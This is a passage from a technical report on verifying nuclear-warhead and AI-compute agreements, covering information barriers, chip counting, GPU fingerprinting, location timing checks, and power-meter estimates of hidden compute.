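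IBX II uses the template method, like Sandia's TRIS. The researchers designed two cards that plug into the Apple. One supplies high voltage to a sodium iodide detector, and the other turns each detected gamma ray into a number that represents its energy. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and groups them into 12 broad energy bins. It then compares these counts with the template in the same kind of chi-square test, using the template's count in each bin as the variance. The parties would have to negotiate the value at which the device rejects an item.

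Kütt and Glaser tested the detector on small laboratory sources. The reference item was cobalt-60, and the "invalid" item was the same cobalt-60 with a weak cesium-137 source added. They measured each item 150 times, and the chi-square values for the two items did not overlap. In a separate comparison, the detector's spectra were essentially as good as a modern system's. The results are encouraging for such a simple computer, but the tests did not include plutonium, a warhead or an adversary trying to fool the device.

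Even here, the low computing power limits how quickly the system can record gamma rays. It takes about 50 microseconds to process each ray and cannot record another during that time. At 2,000 rays per second, about 9.5 percent of the counts overlap with another ray, and overlaps increase quickly at higher rates. The team's previous prototype had an 866 MHz processor that ran Linux, but the processor's design was proprietary. The new program is about 4,000 bytes long and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory, so both sides could realistically examine all of it.

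The argument from age works only if the chip is actually old or an exact copy of the old design. A company still manufactures the 6502, and a host could hide a modern chip in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate using X-ray microscopy to compare a chip with the original design, and ways to confirm a component's age directly. Their plug-in cards raise a separate problem because they are new designs, and one contains a ready-made power module. The researchers say they could replace the module with separate parts that are easier to inspect.

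The device that stores the template could also hide something. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) proposes keeping sensitive information only on punched cards, because people can see every hole in a card, whereas a memory chip might contain hidden circuits. The host would still have to guard the cards as carefully as any other copy of the secret.

### Sandia's modular barrier

Sandia chose modern hardware and concentrated on who supplies each part. The Sandia paper *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of chip for processing the secret measurement. It compares them by cost and by extraneous functionality, meaning anything the chip can do that the treaty does not require. A chip made for a single purpose has the least extraneous functionality but costs the most to develop. A general-purpose processor is cheap but can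 run almost any program, including a malicious one. The field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal circuits the user configures after it leaves the factory, falls between the two.

Sandia selected an FPGA for its modular barrier. As Brotz, Polack and colleagues explain in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, the same hardware could process data from different sensors. The two sides could then examine the hardware design once and reuse the result, along with common parts of the firmware (the configuration and code loaded into the chip). But a flaw in the shared hardware would affect every measurement that depends on it.

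*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's new way of dividing the work. The design keeps TRIS's separation between a "red" side, which handles the secret, and a "black" side, which receives the harmless result. The host supplies the red hardware and the inspector supplies the red firmware. Each also brings its own black side, so both can read the result on equipment they trust.

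This arrangement reduces the most obvious fears, since the host does not have to search the inspector's circuit boards for a concealed radio and the inspector does not have to accept measurement software written by the host. But the host still has to examine the inspector's firmware, because the firmware could encode a secret in the choice of results. The inspector also has to authenticate the host's chip, because the chip could run the firmware incorrectly in certain situations.

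The FPGA may give the inspector a modest advantage. If the host has to commit to the hardware before seeing the firmware, it will not know exactly which circuits the firmware will create, so it will be harder to target them with a hidden switch. The advantage shrinks if the host then gets the firmware for several months of certification while it still controls the hardware. Separate provisioning is still a design concept, and a test with a determined team on each side would show more about its value than a demonstration in which everyone cooperates.

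Sandia's engineers also worked on how to examine the equipment. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz treats certification and authentication as the same task, in which both sides confirm that the device does everything they agreed on and nothing else. He proposes doing this at each stage of development, starting with a complete written list of permitted functions.

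For a circuit board, the examiners first compare the circuit diagram with that list. If it matches, they check the list of all connections between components against the diagram, then the physical layout against the connection list, and finally the finished board against the layout. They check software in a similar way, comparing the source code with the requirements and the compiled program with the source code.

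If the examiners already trust one copy of a compiled program, they can make an exact comparison by checking its hash against the hash of the installed copy, and even a one-bit change will show. They need a functional comparison when the two items have different forms. Source code looks nothing like a compiled program, and different compilers translate the same source differently, so the examiners have to work out what each item does. Brotz expects some doubt to remain even after a functional comparison finds a match. He names eight kinds of functional comparison that treaty equipment could need and says that many of the tools are still research projects or do not exist.

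He suggests using blind tests to measure how well each tool works. One organization would prepare faithful designs and secretly altered ones, and another would try to tell them apart. The testers would record how often a tool accepts a faithful design and how often it catches an altered one. Both rates matter. If a device had to pass eight comparisons, and each wrongly rejected 2 percent of faithful designs, a faithful device would have about a 15 percent chance of failing at least one. An attacker would look for the comparison that misses the most alterations. Blind tests are a sensible way to improve the tools, but they measure performance only against the tricks the testers think of.

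### Why no search proves a device clean

Examiners who find no hidden switch in a device may have missed one. They also can't try every possible trigger. If a particular 64-bit pattern activates the switch, a machine that tried a billion patterns a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and a designer could use a longer pattern or make the trigger also depend on temperature or elapsed time.

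There is no accepted method for proving that a complex electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. Mathematicians can prove that a sufficiently simple program meets a written specification, which gives much stronger assurance than testing. But the proof covers only the program and relies on the specification's assumptions. It does not show that the factory made the chip correctly, or that nobody can extract information in a way the specification overlooked.

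Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and colleagues discuss the consequences for warhead inspections in INMM's workshop proceedings, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). They accept that engineers can build strong information barriers, citing the UK-Norway device, but doubt that any electronic system would satisfy "truly skeptical" hosts and inspectors. Some changes to a chip are too subtle for existing inspection methods to find. The inspector normally cannot examine the equipment again after a secret measurement, so a switch that worked only during the inspection might never be found.

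This is a strong objection to any claim of certainty, but electronic barriers can still be useful. Glaser himself later worked on the 6502 detector, and in 2018 he presented it alongside the non-electronic approach. A treaty can rely on a device that is not provably perfect if the remaining doubt is small compared with the benefit of the agreement and the inspector's other evidence. How small it must be is a political decision, and rivals will probably accept less doubt than Britain and Norway did.

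### Keeping electronics away from the secret

The non-electronic approach avoids storing the secret in readable form. It relies on a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, in which the host shows that two objects match without revealing what either is like. The Princeton researchers planned to use bubble detectors, which are small tubes of gel filled with tiny liquid droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet it strikes into a visible bubble that stays in place. People can count the bubbles later but can't tell which neutron source produced which bubble.

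Suppose a genuine reference warhead would produce 4,000 bubbles in a detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detector to neutrons until it contains about 6,000. The two sides have agreed that a genuine item should bring the total to about 10,000. The inspector sees the detector in front of the inspected item and afterwards counts the bubbles. An imitation that produces only 3,500 bubbles would bring the total to about 9,500.

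Neutrons arrive at random, so the counts vary by chance. They follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation, or typical spread, is the square root of the average. For an average of 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, so a total of 9,500 is five standard deviations below the average. Chance alone would produce a total that low only about once in 3.5 million measurements.

Random variation in the totals could also reveal the secret count. If the host always preloaded exactly 6,000 bubbles, all the variation would come from the warhead, and the totals would have a spread of √4,000, or about 63. An inspector who saw many totals could measure this spread and square it to recover the secret 4,000.

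The host prevents this by drawing the preload at random from a Poisson distribution with an average of 6,000 and a spread of about 77. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total has an average of 10,000 and a spread of 100. If another genuine warhead type produced 2,000 bubbles, the host would preload an average of 8,000, and the totals would have the same distribution, so a genuine item's total gives no information about its own count.

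A dishonest host could preload 6,500 bubbles to make the imitation reach 10,000. To prevent this, the inspector compares the suspect item with a reference warhead and randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the two items. The table shows the expected totals if the host prepares one detector for a genuine warhead and the other for the imitation.

| Inspector's choice | Reference warhead | Imitation |
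|---|---|---|
| Detectors go where the host hoped | 6,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 | 6,500 + 3,500 = 10,000 |
| Inspector swaps the detectors | 6,500 + 4,000 = 10,500 | 6,000 + 3,500 = 9,500 |

The host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in each round. If the two sides repeat the procedure five times with freshly prepared detectors, the chance of escaping every time is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. But like the template method, this method requires a genuine reference item. One remedy is for the inspector to choose the reference at random from warheads already mounted on missiles.

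The INMM paper reports computer simulations in which the item stood between a source of high-energy neutrons and an array of 367 detectors. The detectors form a rough image, which should be uniform if the item is genuine. An agreed total of only 1,000 per detector was enough to reveal large changes, such as the replacement of tungsten with lead. Detecting small changes takes more neutrons. If the worked example used one-tenth as many neutrons, the imitation's total would be near 950 instead of 1,000. The spread would be about 32, so the total would be only 1.6 spreads low, which happens by chance fairly often.

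Unlike electronic barriers, this approach lets the inspector examine the detectors thoroughly after they measure a genuine item, because they hold no secret at that point. The neutron source still uses electronics, but it records nothing about the warhead, and the inspector can study it too.

However, a mistake can reveal the secret the method protects. If a technician forgot to preload a detector, the inspector would count about 4,000 bubbles and learn the sensitive number directly. With 367 detectors, the wrong set of preloads could produce an image of the differences between two objects. Philippe and colleagues note that this risk discourages cheating, but that the system may need a safeguard against honest errors. Bubble detectors are also sensitive to temperature, so the parties would have to control the conditions carefully.

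Sandia physicist Peter Marleau raises another objection in *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017), an article written by the laboratory and published in R&D World. He argues that secret preloading gives the host too much control over the measurement. The inspector has to stay away from the detectors while they contain the preload, and may find it hard to trust equipment prepared out of sight. Random assignment partly answers this objection because it catches preloads that suit only one item, but it does not rule out every way of tampering with the detector itself.

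Marleau's team built an alternative called CONFIDANTE that needs no preload. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single neutron detector, and a cylinder with a pattern of openings rotates around the detector. The pattern on one half of the cylinder is the inverse of that on the other half. Whenever an opening lets through neutrons from one part of the first object, the opposite wall blocks those from the matching part of the second. If the objects are identical and correctly placed, the detector counts neutrons at a steady rate.

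The team tested CONFIDANTE at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with plutonium dioxide hemispheres. The rate was steady for two identical hemispheres but not for a pair of different objects. The experiment shows that the principle works with real plutonium, although the researchers knew beforehand which objects matched. The method still needs a trusted reference warhead. The steady rate would depend partly on how strongly the objects emit neutrons, so the host would have to decide whether that information was sensitive.

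Poor alignment is a more immediate problem, because it could reveal the outlines of the objects. Marleau suggests reducing the data in real time to a single number that shows only whether the rate is steady. This would protect against accidents, but if an electronic device calculates the number, the host and the inspector again have to agree that the device discards everything else.

R. Scott Kemp and colleagues proposed combining a physical measurement of an object's shape and isotopes with a physical counterpart of a cryptographic hash. The inspector compares the object's hash with that of a reference object, instead of comparing their images. According to the abstract of the group's 2016 paper, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, the protection "does not rely on electronics or software". Kemp described the method as unspoofable,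 but that claim depends on people carrying out the protocol correctly and on the reference being genuine.

### From small programs to learned models

Many proposed sensors for AI data centers would run far more software than these detectors. Joint design would still help, because the parties could agree on the specification and publish the code for outsiders to criticize. One reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would take about 12 years to read a program of five million lines. A government could afford a team large enough to do it in months. But a single reading would not show that the reviewers had found every deliberate flaw, and they would also have to examine each update.

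A learned model poses a different problem because its behavior comes mainly from its weights, which a reviewer cannot read as a list of instructions. In Brotz's terms, an exact comparison still works, since the two sides can hash the model and confirm that the installed copy is the one they approved. A functional comparison is much harder because it requires a list of what the model should do. The parties could write such a list for a power meter, but "recognize every kind of AI training" is too vague to check a model against.

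The 6502 could handle some simple monitoring tasks, such as adding up one power reading per second and releasing a monthly total. It could not keep up with a network tap on a 400-gigabit link, where about 50,000 bytes would arrive during each tick of its 1 MHz clock. Even a small learned model with a million numbers would need about 15 times the memory the chip can address directly. The 6502 has no multiplication instruction and needs roughly 100 clock cycles to multiply two small numbers, so a million multiplications would take about 100 seconds. That might be fast enough to classify a few power readings, but not to examine traffic between thousands of chips.

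Sandia's modular barrier is better suited to larger tasks. An FPGA can run a small learned model, and the red-black separation would limit what the model could reveal, however complicated it was. Separate provisioning would let the inspector supply the model while the host kept control of the hardware. The host would still have to check that the model did not leak secrets through its verdicts, and the inspector would still have to trust the host's chip to run the model faithfully.

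Physical zero-knowledge measurement is the hardest of these approaches to transfer to AI data centers. It works because neutron counts add up and because a genuine warhead closely resembles others of its type. Data on a network cable do not add up in this way. Permitted AI jobs can also differ from one another as much as they differ from forbidden ones, so there is usually no reference job that every honest host's activity should match. A computational zero-knowledge proof does not need a reference object, but it does need a digital record of the job that the inspector has reason to trust.

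## Exporting a number: chip counts and compute totals

The simplest sensors proposed for AI data centers release a single number, either how many AI chips are present or how much arithmetic they performed. Neither number requires a learned model to compute, so both sides could realistically read all of the software. It is harder to ensure that the number reflects the real chips, because even a counter that works correctly gives the wrong total if the host has hidden some chips or replaced them with decoys.

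### Counting chips by their keys

A device in the data center could count the AI chips by checking a digital signature from each one. The parties would first compile a register of every chip's public key, while the matching private key stays inside the chip. At each count, the device sends every chip a new random number over the building's internal network. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the device checks the signature against the register. The device counts each chip with a valid signature once and releases only the total, so the inspector does not learn which chips the host keeps in which building.

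The host can lower the total by unplugging chips before the count, and has a reason to if the treaty caps the number of chips. Comparing the total with the register can reveal this. If the register lists 20,000 chips for a country and only 18,000 respond across all the host's sites, the host has to account for the other 2,000. The sites would need to count at the same time, because otherwise one chip could be counted at two sites and make up for a missing one.

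Chip counts and compute totals depend on a complete register of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest building one from the host's declarations and physical inspections, or from the factories that make the chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is narrow and developers may be able to spread one training run over many small sites. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. If the host has diverted 1 percent of its chips and the inspector asks to see 300 chosen at random from the register, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will be missing. Chips already in use are harder to account for because nobody tracked them from the start.

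The keys are another weak point. A host that extracts a chip's private key can copy it into a cheap decoy, leave the decoy in the rack to be counted in the chip's place, and move the real chip to a secret site. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security issue. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features, which supply keys of this kind, to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They say focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might be able to extract a key. A state that owns the chips could afford both tools and take as long as it needed.

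### Physical fingerprints

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the small differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. A GPU contains many processing blocks (132 in an Nvidia H200). The proposed program has the blocks all try to add 1 to a shared counter at the same time, and each block records the value it finds. The order in which the blocks reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the values recorded over many rounds form a fingerprint.

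A host could record one fingerprint and replay it forever, so the program also takes a number, called a seed, that sets which threads race and how long each waits. Different seeds give different fingerprints. The inspector would record a chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds at registration and later use each seed only once.

The researchers rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight runs per chip and seed as the reference and tested whether the other two matched the right chip. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. The better match of two runs was the right chip every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 percent.

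That is a good result for software that needs no extra equipment, but it could still mean many errors at treaty scale. At an error rate of 1.5 percent, the upper end of the interval, the method would misidentify 300 chips in a data center with 20,000. The rate could also rise as the register fills with similar chips. The test always chose the closest registered chip, so its accuracy figure does not show how often the method would accept an unregistered one. Tee and Happel call for tests of whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and changes in temperature.

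Even small speedups are a problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the host found a way to run the program 1 percent faster, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fiber to reach a chip 2,900 kilometers away and return. The method also fails if the host can simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers. As a defense, Tee and Happel suggest keeping other fingerprinting programs in reserve so that the host never knows which one comes next, but that would be hard to reconcile with certification.

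The unused seeds and reference fingerprints are the inspector's secret, and the counting device would have to keep them safe inside the host's building. In the warhead detectors that used templates, the stored reference was the host's secret instead.

### Timing checks on location

A chip with a genuine key or fingerprint could still answer from another site over a fast link. Timing limits how far away it can be. If a server sends a challenge and the reply arrives after time t, the chip is at most vt/2 away, where v is the signal's speed. Signals in ordinary fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 kilometers. Several servers in known places can narrow the area further. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged that software alone could do this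 at fairly low cost.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used response timings to check the locations of rented machines. For an Nvidia B200, 169 measuring stations around the world responded. After the researchers discarded one physically impossible reply, the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center. For an older V100, 167 stations placed it within 270 kilometers of the claimed site. In both cases, the timings ruled out all 11 false locations tested. An earlier measurement of a machine in Sofia, with fewer and more distant reference points, could not rule out Reykjavik.

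The same study combined timing with a fingerprint based on how long each processing block takes to reach different parts of memory. This fingerprint was very stable during six hours at full load, and it separated two chips with 100 percent accuracy. But the two chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, so the result does not show that the method can distinguish thousands of chips of the same model. The method may be more useful for checking the type of chip. The V100, H200 and B200 each showed a distinct memory layout, so a device could report how many chips of each type it found.

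Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint stops a host from placing a relay at the declared site to answer for a distant chip. But they timed replies from the machine's network port and took the fingerprint separately, so a relay could answer the timing probes itself and pass the slower fingerprint task to a chip elsewhere. The distance limit also assumes ordinary fiber. Over a microwave link, where signals travel at nearly the speed of light, the limit would rise from 79 kilometers to about 118.

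The host can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the fastest available link allows. A quick reply therefore shows that whatever sent it is nearby, but a slow one may also come from nearby. The host can also cut the power or refuse to run the test, though the inspector would then at least know that something needs explaining.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed location checks as a way to enforce American export controls. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favored centrally run timing checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the servers, and expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". The checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET warns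 that their shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

A commercial version already exists, and it estimates location from communication delays to Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it. Congress is considering a wider requirement, the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

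These systems are poor models for a treaty between rivals. They are meant to catch smugglers, who have far fewer resources than a state that controls the building, the network and the chips. They also give an American company or agency a list of which chips are where, whereas a verdict-only sensor would keep that list inside the host's facility. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as a backdoor, which Nvidia denies.

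### Seals, cameras and the limits of a count

The least technical way to count chips is to open the racks and look. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could do this immediately if the host let them in. The inspectors would count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras to make sure none leave. The cameras would also record the building's layout and staff, so a verdict-only version would process the video locally and report only whether anyone had opened a sealed rack. The agreed count would then stand until the next inspection. Unlike a roll call, this method covers chips that the host never connects to the network.

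A rack count misses chips in rooms that the inspectors never enter. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for hidden rooms as nuclear safeguards inspectors do, by comparing the building with its plans, including during construction. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers seals and physical fingerprints useful but would not rely on them alone. He doubts that anyone will soon make equipment fully tamper-evident against a highly capable state, so his design adds cameras, sensors and possibly guards from diverse backgrounds. A sensor that exports one small number may therefore need fairly intrusive monitoring around it.

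Even a perfect chip count covers only the sites it includes, and it does not show what the chips did. It is also a poor measure of capacity unless it includes the chip type. An A100, for example, peaks at about 3 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, less than a third of the 10^15 assumed in the examples here.

### From electric power to a compute total

Every operation uses energy, so an inspector can use a power meter to estimate what the chips did. The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues describes how this could work. The inspector estimates the total computing from measurements, then calculates how much of it the host's declared jobs account for. A large remainder suggests hidden work.

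In the simplest version, the meter only shows how many chips were busy and for how long. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, and at 10^15 operations per second each chip-hour could yield at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations. If the host declares a training job of 6 × 10^24 operations, and the inspector assumes that good engineers would achieve 40 percent utilization, the job should have taken

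6 × 10^24 / (0.4 × 3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 4.2 million chip-hours.

The host may have spent the other 3 million chip-hours on a hidden second job, or its software may have run at only 23 percent utilization. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They suggest that inspectors use a utilization figure that hosts can reach in practice and offer technical help, perhaps with compensation, to hosts that fall short of it.

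A more ambitious version converts energy directly into operations. At each moment, the device multiplies the chips' power by an estimate of how many operations they perform per joule, and adds up the results over the month. The estimate depends on the kind of job, the clock speed, the temperature, the cooling and the wear on the chips. Baker and colleagues think that engineers could model this relationship fairly precisely for a given kind of job, but the inspector does not know in advance which kind will run.

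The result counts every operation the hardware performed, including repeats. During training, chips often recompute intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. If a host repeats the whole forward pass, which is about a third of the arithmetic, a job that needs 1.0 × 10^25 operations takes about 1.3 × 10^25. A cheating host could therefore claim that hidden work was recomputation. The treaty could cap the ratio of performed to necessary operations, but banning recomputation entirely would make honest training much less efficient. RAND's remaining option is to compare the power pattern over time with the pattern expected from each declared job, which is close to classifying workloads.

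In all these versions, the inspector also has to confirm that the declared jobs ran. Baker and colleagues propose that a separate, secured computer cluster rerun randomly chosen segments of those jobs and check that the results match. Without this step, the host could invent jobs to account for the suspicious chip-hours.

A host can use ambiguous readings to hide work, even when each explanation is plausible on its own. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the reading from server 1 fits either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, and the reading from server 2 fits either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The host runs the larger amount on each server but claims the smaller, so it declares 100 units of each job and hides another 100 of each. The inspector can prevent this by rejecting claimed combinations that would have been needlessly inefficient.

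The parties also have to choose where to put the meters. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings then include cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and subtracting these adds error. Putting a meter on each server or rack reduces this error. Metering every chip would be the most precise, but it could require changes to the server design and millions of meters across all data centers. Inspectors would also need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

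### Why the range can be too wide

Utilization alone can make a compute total useless near a treaty limit. If the 10,000 chips run at 40 percent utilization for 30 days (2.592 million seconds), they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the inspector knows only that utilization was between 20 and 60 percent, the total could be from 0.5 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 FLOP falls inside that range, so the inspector can neither confirm nor rule out a violation. Narrowing utilization to between 35 and 45 percent would give a total of 0.9 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which still includes the limit.

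An honest host can avoid the dispute by staying far enough below the limit. If utilization could be as high as 60 percent, the host would have to use no more than about 6,400 chips for the month, or run all 10,000 and stop after 19 days. It then loses over a third of its permitted chip time because of the uncertainty, which gives it a reason to reveal more.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a power meter would miss if the host actively tried to fool it. One of the three, Mauricio Baker, also led the RAND paper. They describe a chip's power as

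P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead that the chip draws anyway. The inspector measures only P, while the host can influence everything on the right-hand side. On an Nvidia A100, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, because 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit arithmetic. The numbers themselves mattered too, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

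A host can exploit this even if the inspector has confirmed that the declared job used 16-bit numbers. Such a job took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and the inspector has to accept any amount of energy in that range. The host can run the job at the low end and use the remaining energy for hidden 8-bit operations, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules each. That is enough for about two hidden operations per declared one.

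The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared job leaves free. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses, the hidden work, as a share of that capacity, is at most the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h).

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, and the 2 from the chip running twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, the meter could therefore miss more hidden operations than the chip could perform in the whole period at its declared 16-bit rate.

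This is an upper bound, because one real job may not be able to combine all the most favorable conditions. Kimpson and colleagues also built an attack that used the same energy as an honest run while hiding 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Both figures are too large for a treaty that relies on the meter alone.

The researchers then calculated how much extra information would reduce the upper bound. The table applies their results to the 10,000-chip example, whose capacity over 30 days is 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

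| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work as a share of capacity | Hidden operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared job's number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Energy cost of the declared job, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the real model layers tested | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
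| The chip stays loaded throughout, so its overhead is never that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

Re-running the declared job helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, because voltage rises with clock speed and changes how much energy each operation uses. Without that information, the bound stays near 1. No deployable method provides it yet, though Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal. The 0.34 also assumes that the inspector's hardware closely matches the host's. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2 to 3 percent among A100s but did not test other chip models.

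The large drop to 0.071 comes from assuming that a cheating host's hidden operations do useful work. Multiplying zeros uses the least energy but produces nothing useful, so the estimate relies on measurements of layers from a real language model running on real text, whose operations used about five times as much energy. The assumption is sensible, but it rests on two configurations of one model, and a host would look for useful work that uses less energy.

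Kimpson and colleagues also consider what happens if the hidden job must use 16-bit numbers, as they expect for training a leading model. The first bound then falls from 1.16 to 0.66. The 16-bit requirement may not hold for newer chips, which can train models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format the A100 does not support.

The figures in the right-hand column are only illustrative. The measurements came from individual A100s, mostly through the chips' own energy counters, and the researchers could not control the chips' clock speed. An external meter would add errors from power conversion and cooling. The figures also give no bound for a whole facility, where the host could spread declared and hidden work over thousands of chips in whatever way suits it best. Even if the lowest figure applied, hidden work equal to 15 percent of the 10^25 limit could go undetected each month.

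### What averaging removes

A power meter that samples a thousand times a second collects about 2.6 billion readings in 30 days. In a record this detailed, changes in the rhythm of training steps could show when the host altered its model or software, and pauses could show when hardware failed or engineers saved a copy of the model. Other physical signals can reveal still more. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered features of a model's design from a GPU's magnetic field or memory traffic.

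Averaging over longer periods removes more of these details. If a training step takes five seconds, a 15-minute average covers 180 steps and hides their timing, but still shows when large jobs start and stop. Daily averages hide most start times but still show which days were busy. A single monthly total removes the pattern within the month, and rounding it to three significant digits leaves about ten bits of information. A series of monthly totals would still show the growth of the host's AI program.

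The inspector may lose little by accepting the average. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, the host can vary the energy per operation and the overhead freely within their ranges, so the detailed record does not improve on an estimate of total computation made from total energy alone. Real chips are less flexible, because their power and clock speed can change only in certain ways. An inspector who modeled those limits could probably learn more from the detailed record. A sensor could do this analysis internally and still release only the total, but its software would be larger, giving both sides more to check.

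The same problem affects most ways of narrowing the range. A program that adds up power readings can run on a very simple processor, but its answer becomes reasonably precise only when combined with clock measurements, a model of each type of chip and a secured cluster that repeats parts of declared jobs. The two sides have to authenticate and certify each of these additions, and the cluster would process the host's code and data. The whole system can therefore handle a lot of sensitive information even if the final number leaks little.

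### Which rules a number can verify

Cankaya raises a more basic objection. He expects that even accurate totals, such as a model's training FLOP, would be insufficient against covert development, because they are of little use for checking the rules that governments might want. His examples include keeping an AI system's written reasoning open to monitoring, reporting systems during training, allowing only approved systems to run, and banning uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Two data centers could perform the same number of operations while one serves an approved model for permitted purposes and the other runs a banned model. Cankaya therefore wants a system that can identify each run of a model.

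The objection also applies to some rules about the amount of computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to spend 80 percent of its computing on inference and 20 percent on training, while the whole facility works on one large training run. If the site's total is 10^25 FLOP, the declared training run would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the real one five times as large, but the total would be the same in both cases. The paper proposes attaching a log to each result that adds up all the computation that contributed to it. Such a log would show whether a single model exceeded its limit, but it requires secure equipment that tracks data as it moves between chips.

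Cankaya's argument is convincing for rules about what AI systems are or do, but weaker against totals in general, because a treaty could start with blunter limits. Rival governments may agree more easily on a blunt limit than on a detailed rule whose verification requires access to models and customer data. Baker and colleagues likewise think external sensors suit situations in which a fairly small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much. They expect such situations to be more likely early in an agreement, since developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation.

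The clearest case is a treaty that requires a data center to shut down, because the inspector only needs to know that nothing ran. The rule should require the host to disconnect the chips from power, not just leave them idle. Under Kimpson and colleagues' formula, a host that declares no work could still hide work of up to 0.26 of capacity, because an idle chip's overhead varies so much. With the energy use they measured for real model layers, the figure would be about 0.05. If the chips are disconnected, the meter should read almost zero, and any substantial reading would be evidence of a violation.

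A cap on installed capacity is also suitable. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, discuss agreements that limit the size of data centers as well as training runs. To check a data center's size, the inspector can multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's peak rate, so utilization and the purpose of the work do not matter. A power meter offers a rough cross-check. Wasil and colleagues caution that converting a site's energy use into FLOP may reveal only large violations, but having twice the permitted number of chips would be a large violation.

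A chip count can also show that some sites are unable to exceed a limit on training compute. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, 3,800 chips could not reach 10^25 FLOP in 30 days even at full utilization. But they could pass it in the second month, or sooner by sharing the job with another site. A treaty that relied on this calculation would therefore have to limit how long a run may last and how much data may pass between sites, or cap the host's total chips across all sites.

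## Exporting a flag: sensors that classify workloads

A compute total cannot show whether a data center used its operations for training or inference. To learn that without seeing the host's data, the inspector needs a device that identifies the kind of job the chips are running and releases only a flag, such as "training above the limit". The program that identifies the job is called a workload classifier. Research teams tested several on real AI chips in 2026. The classifiers recognize ordinary training very well but are less reliable when a workload is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Even an accurate classifier will sometimes be wrong, and nobody has settled how the inspector and host should handle a flag that might be a mistake.

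### From readings to a flag

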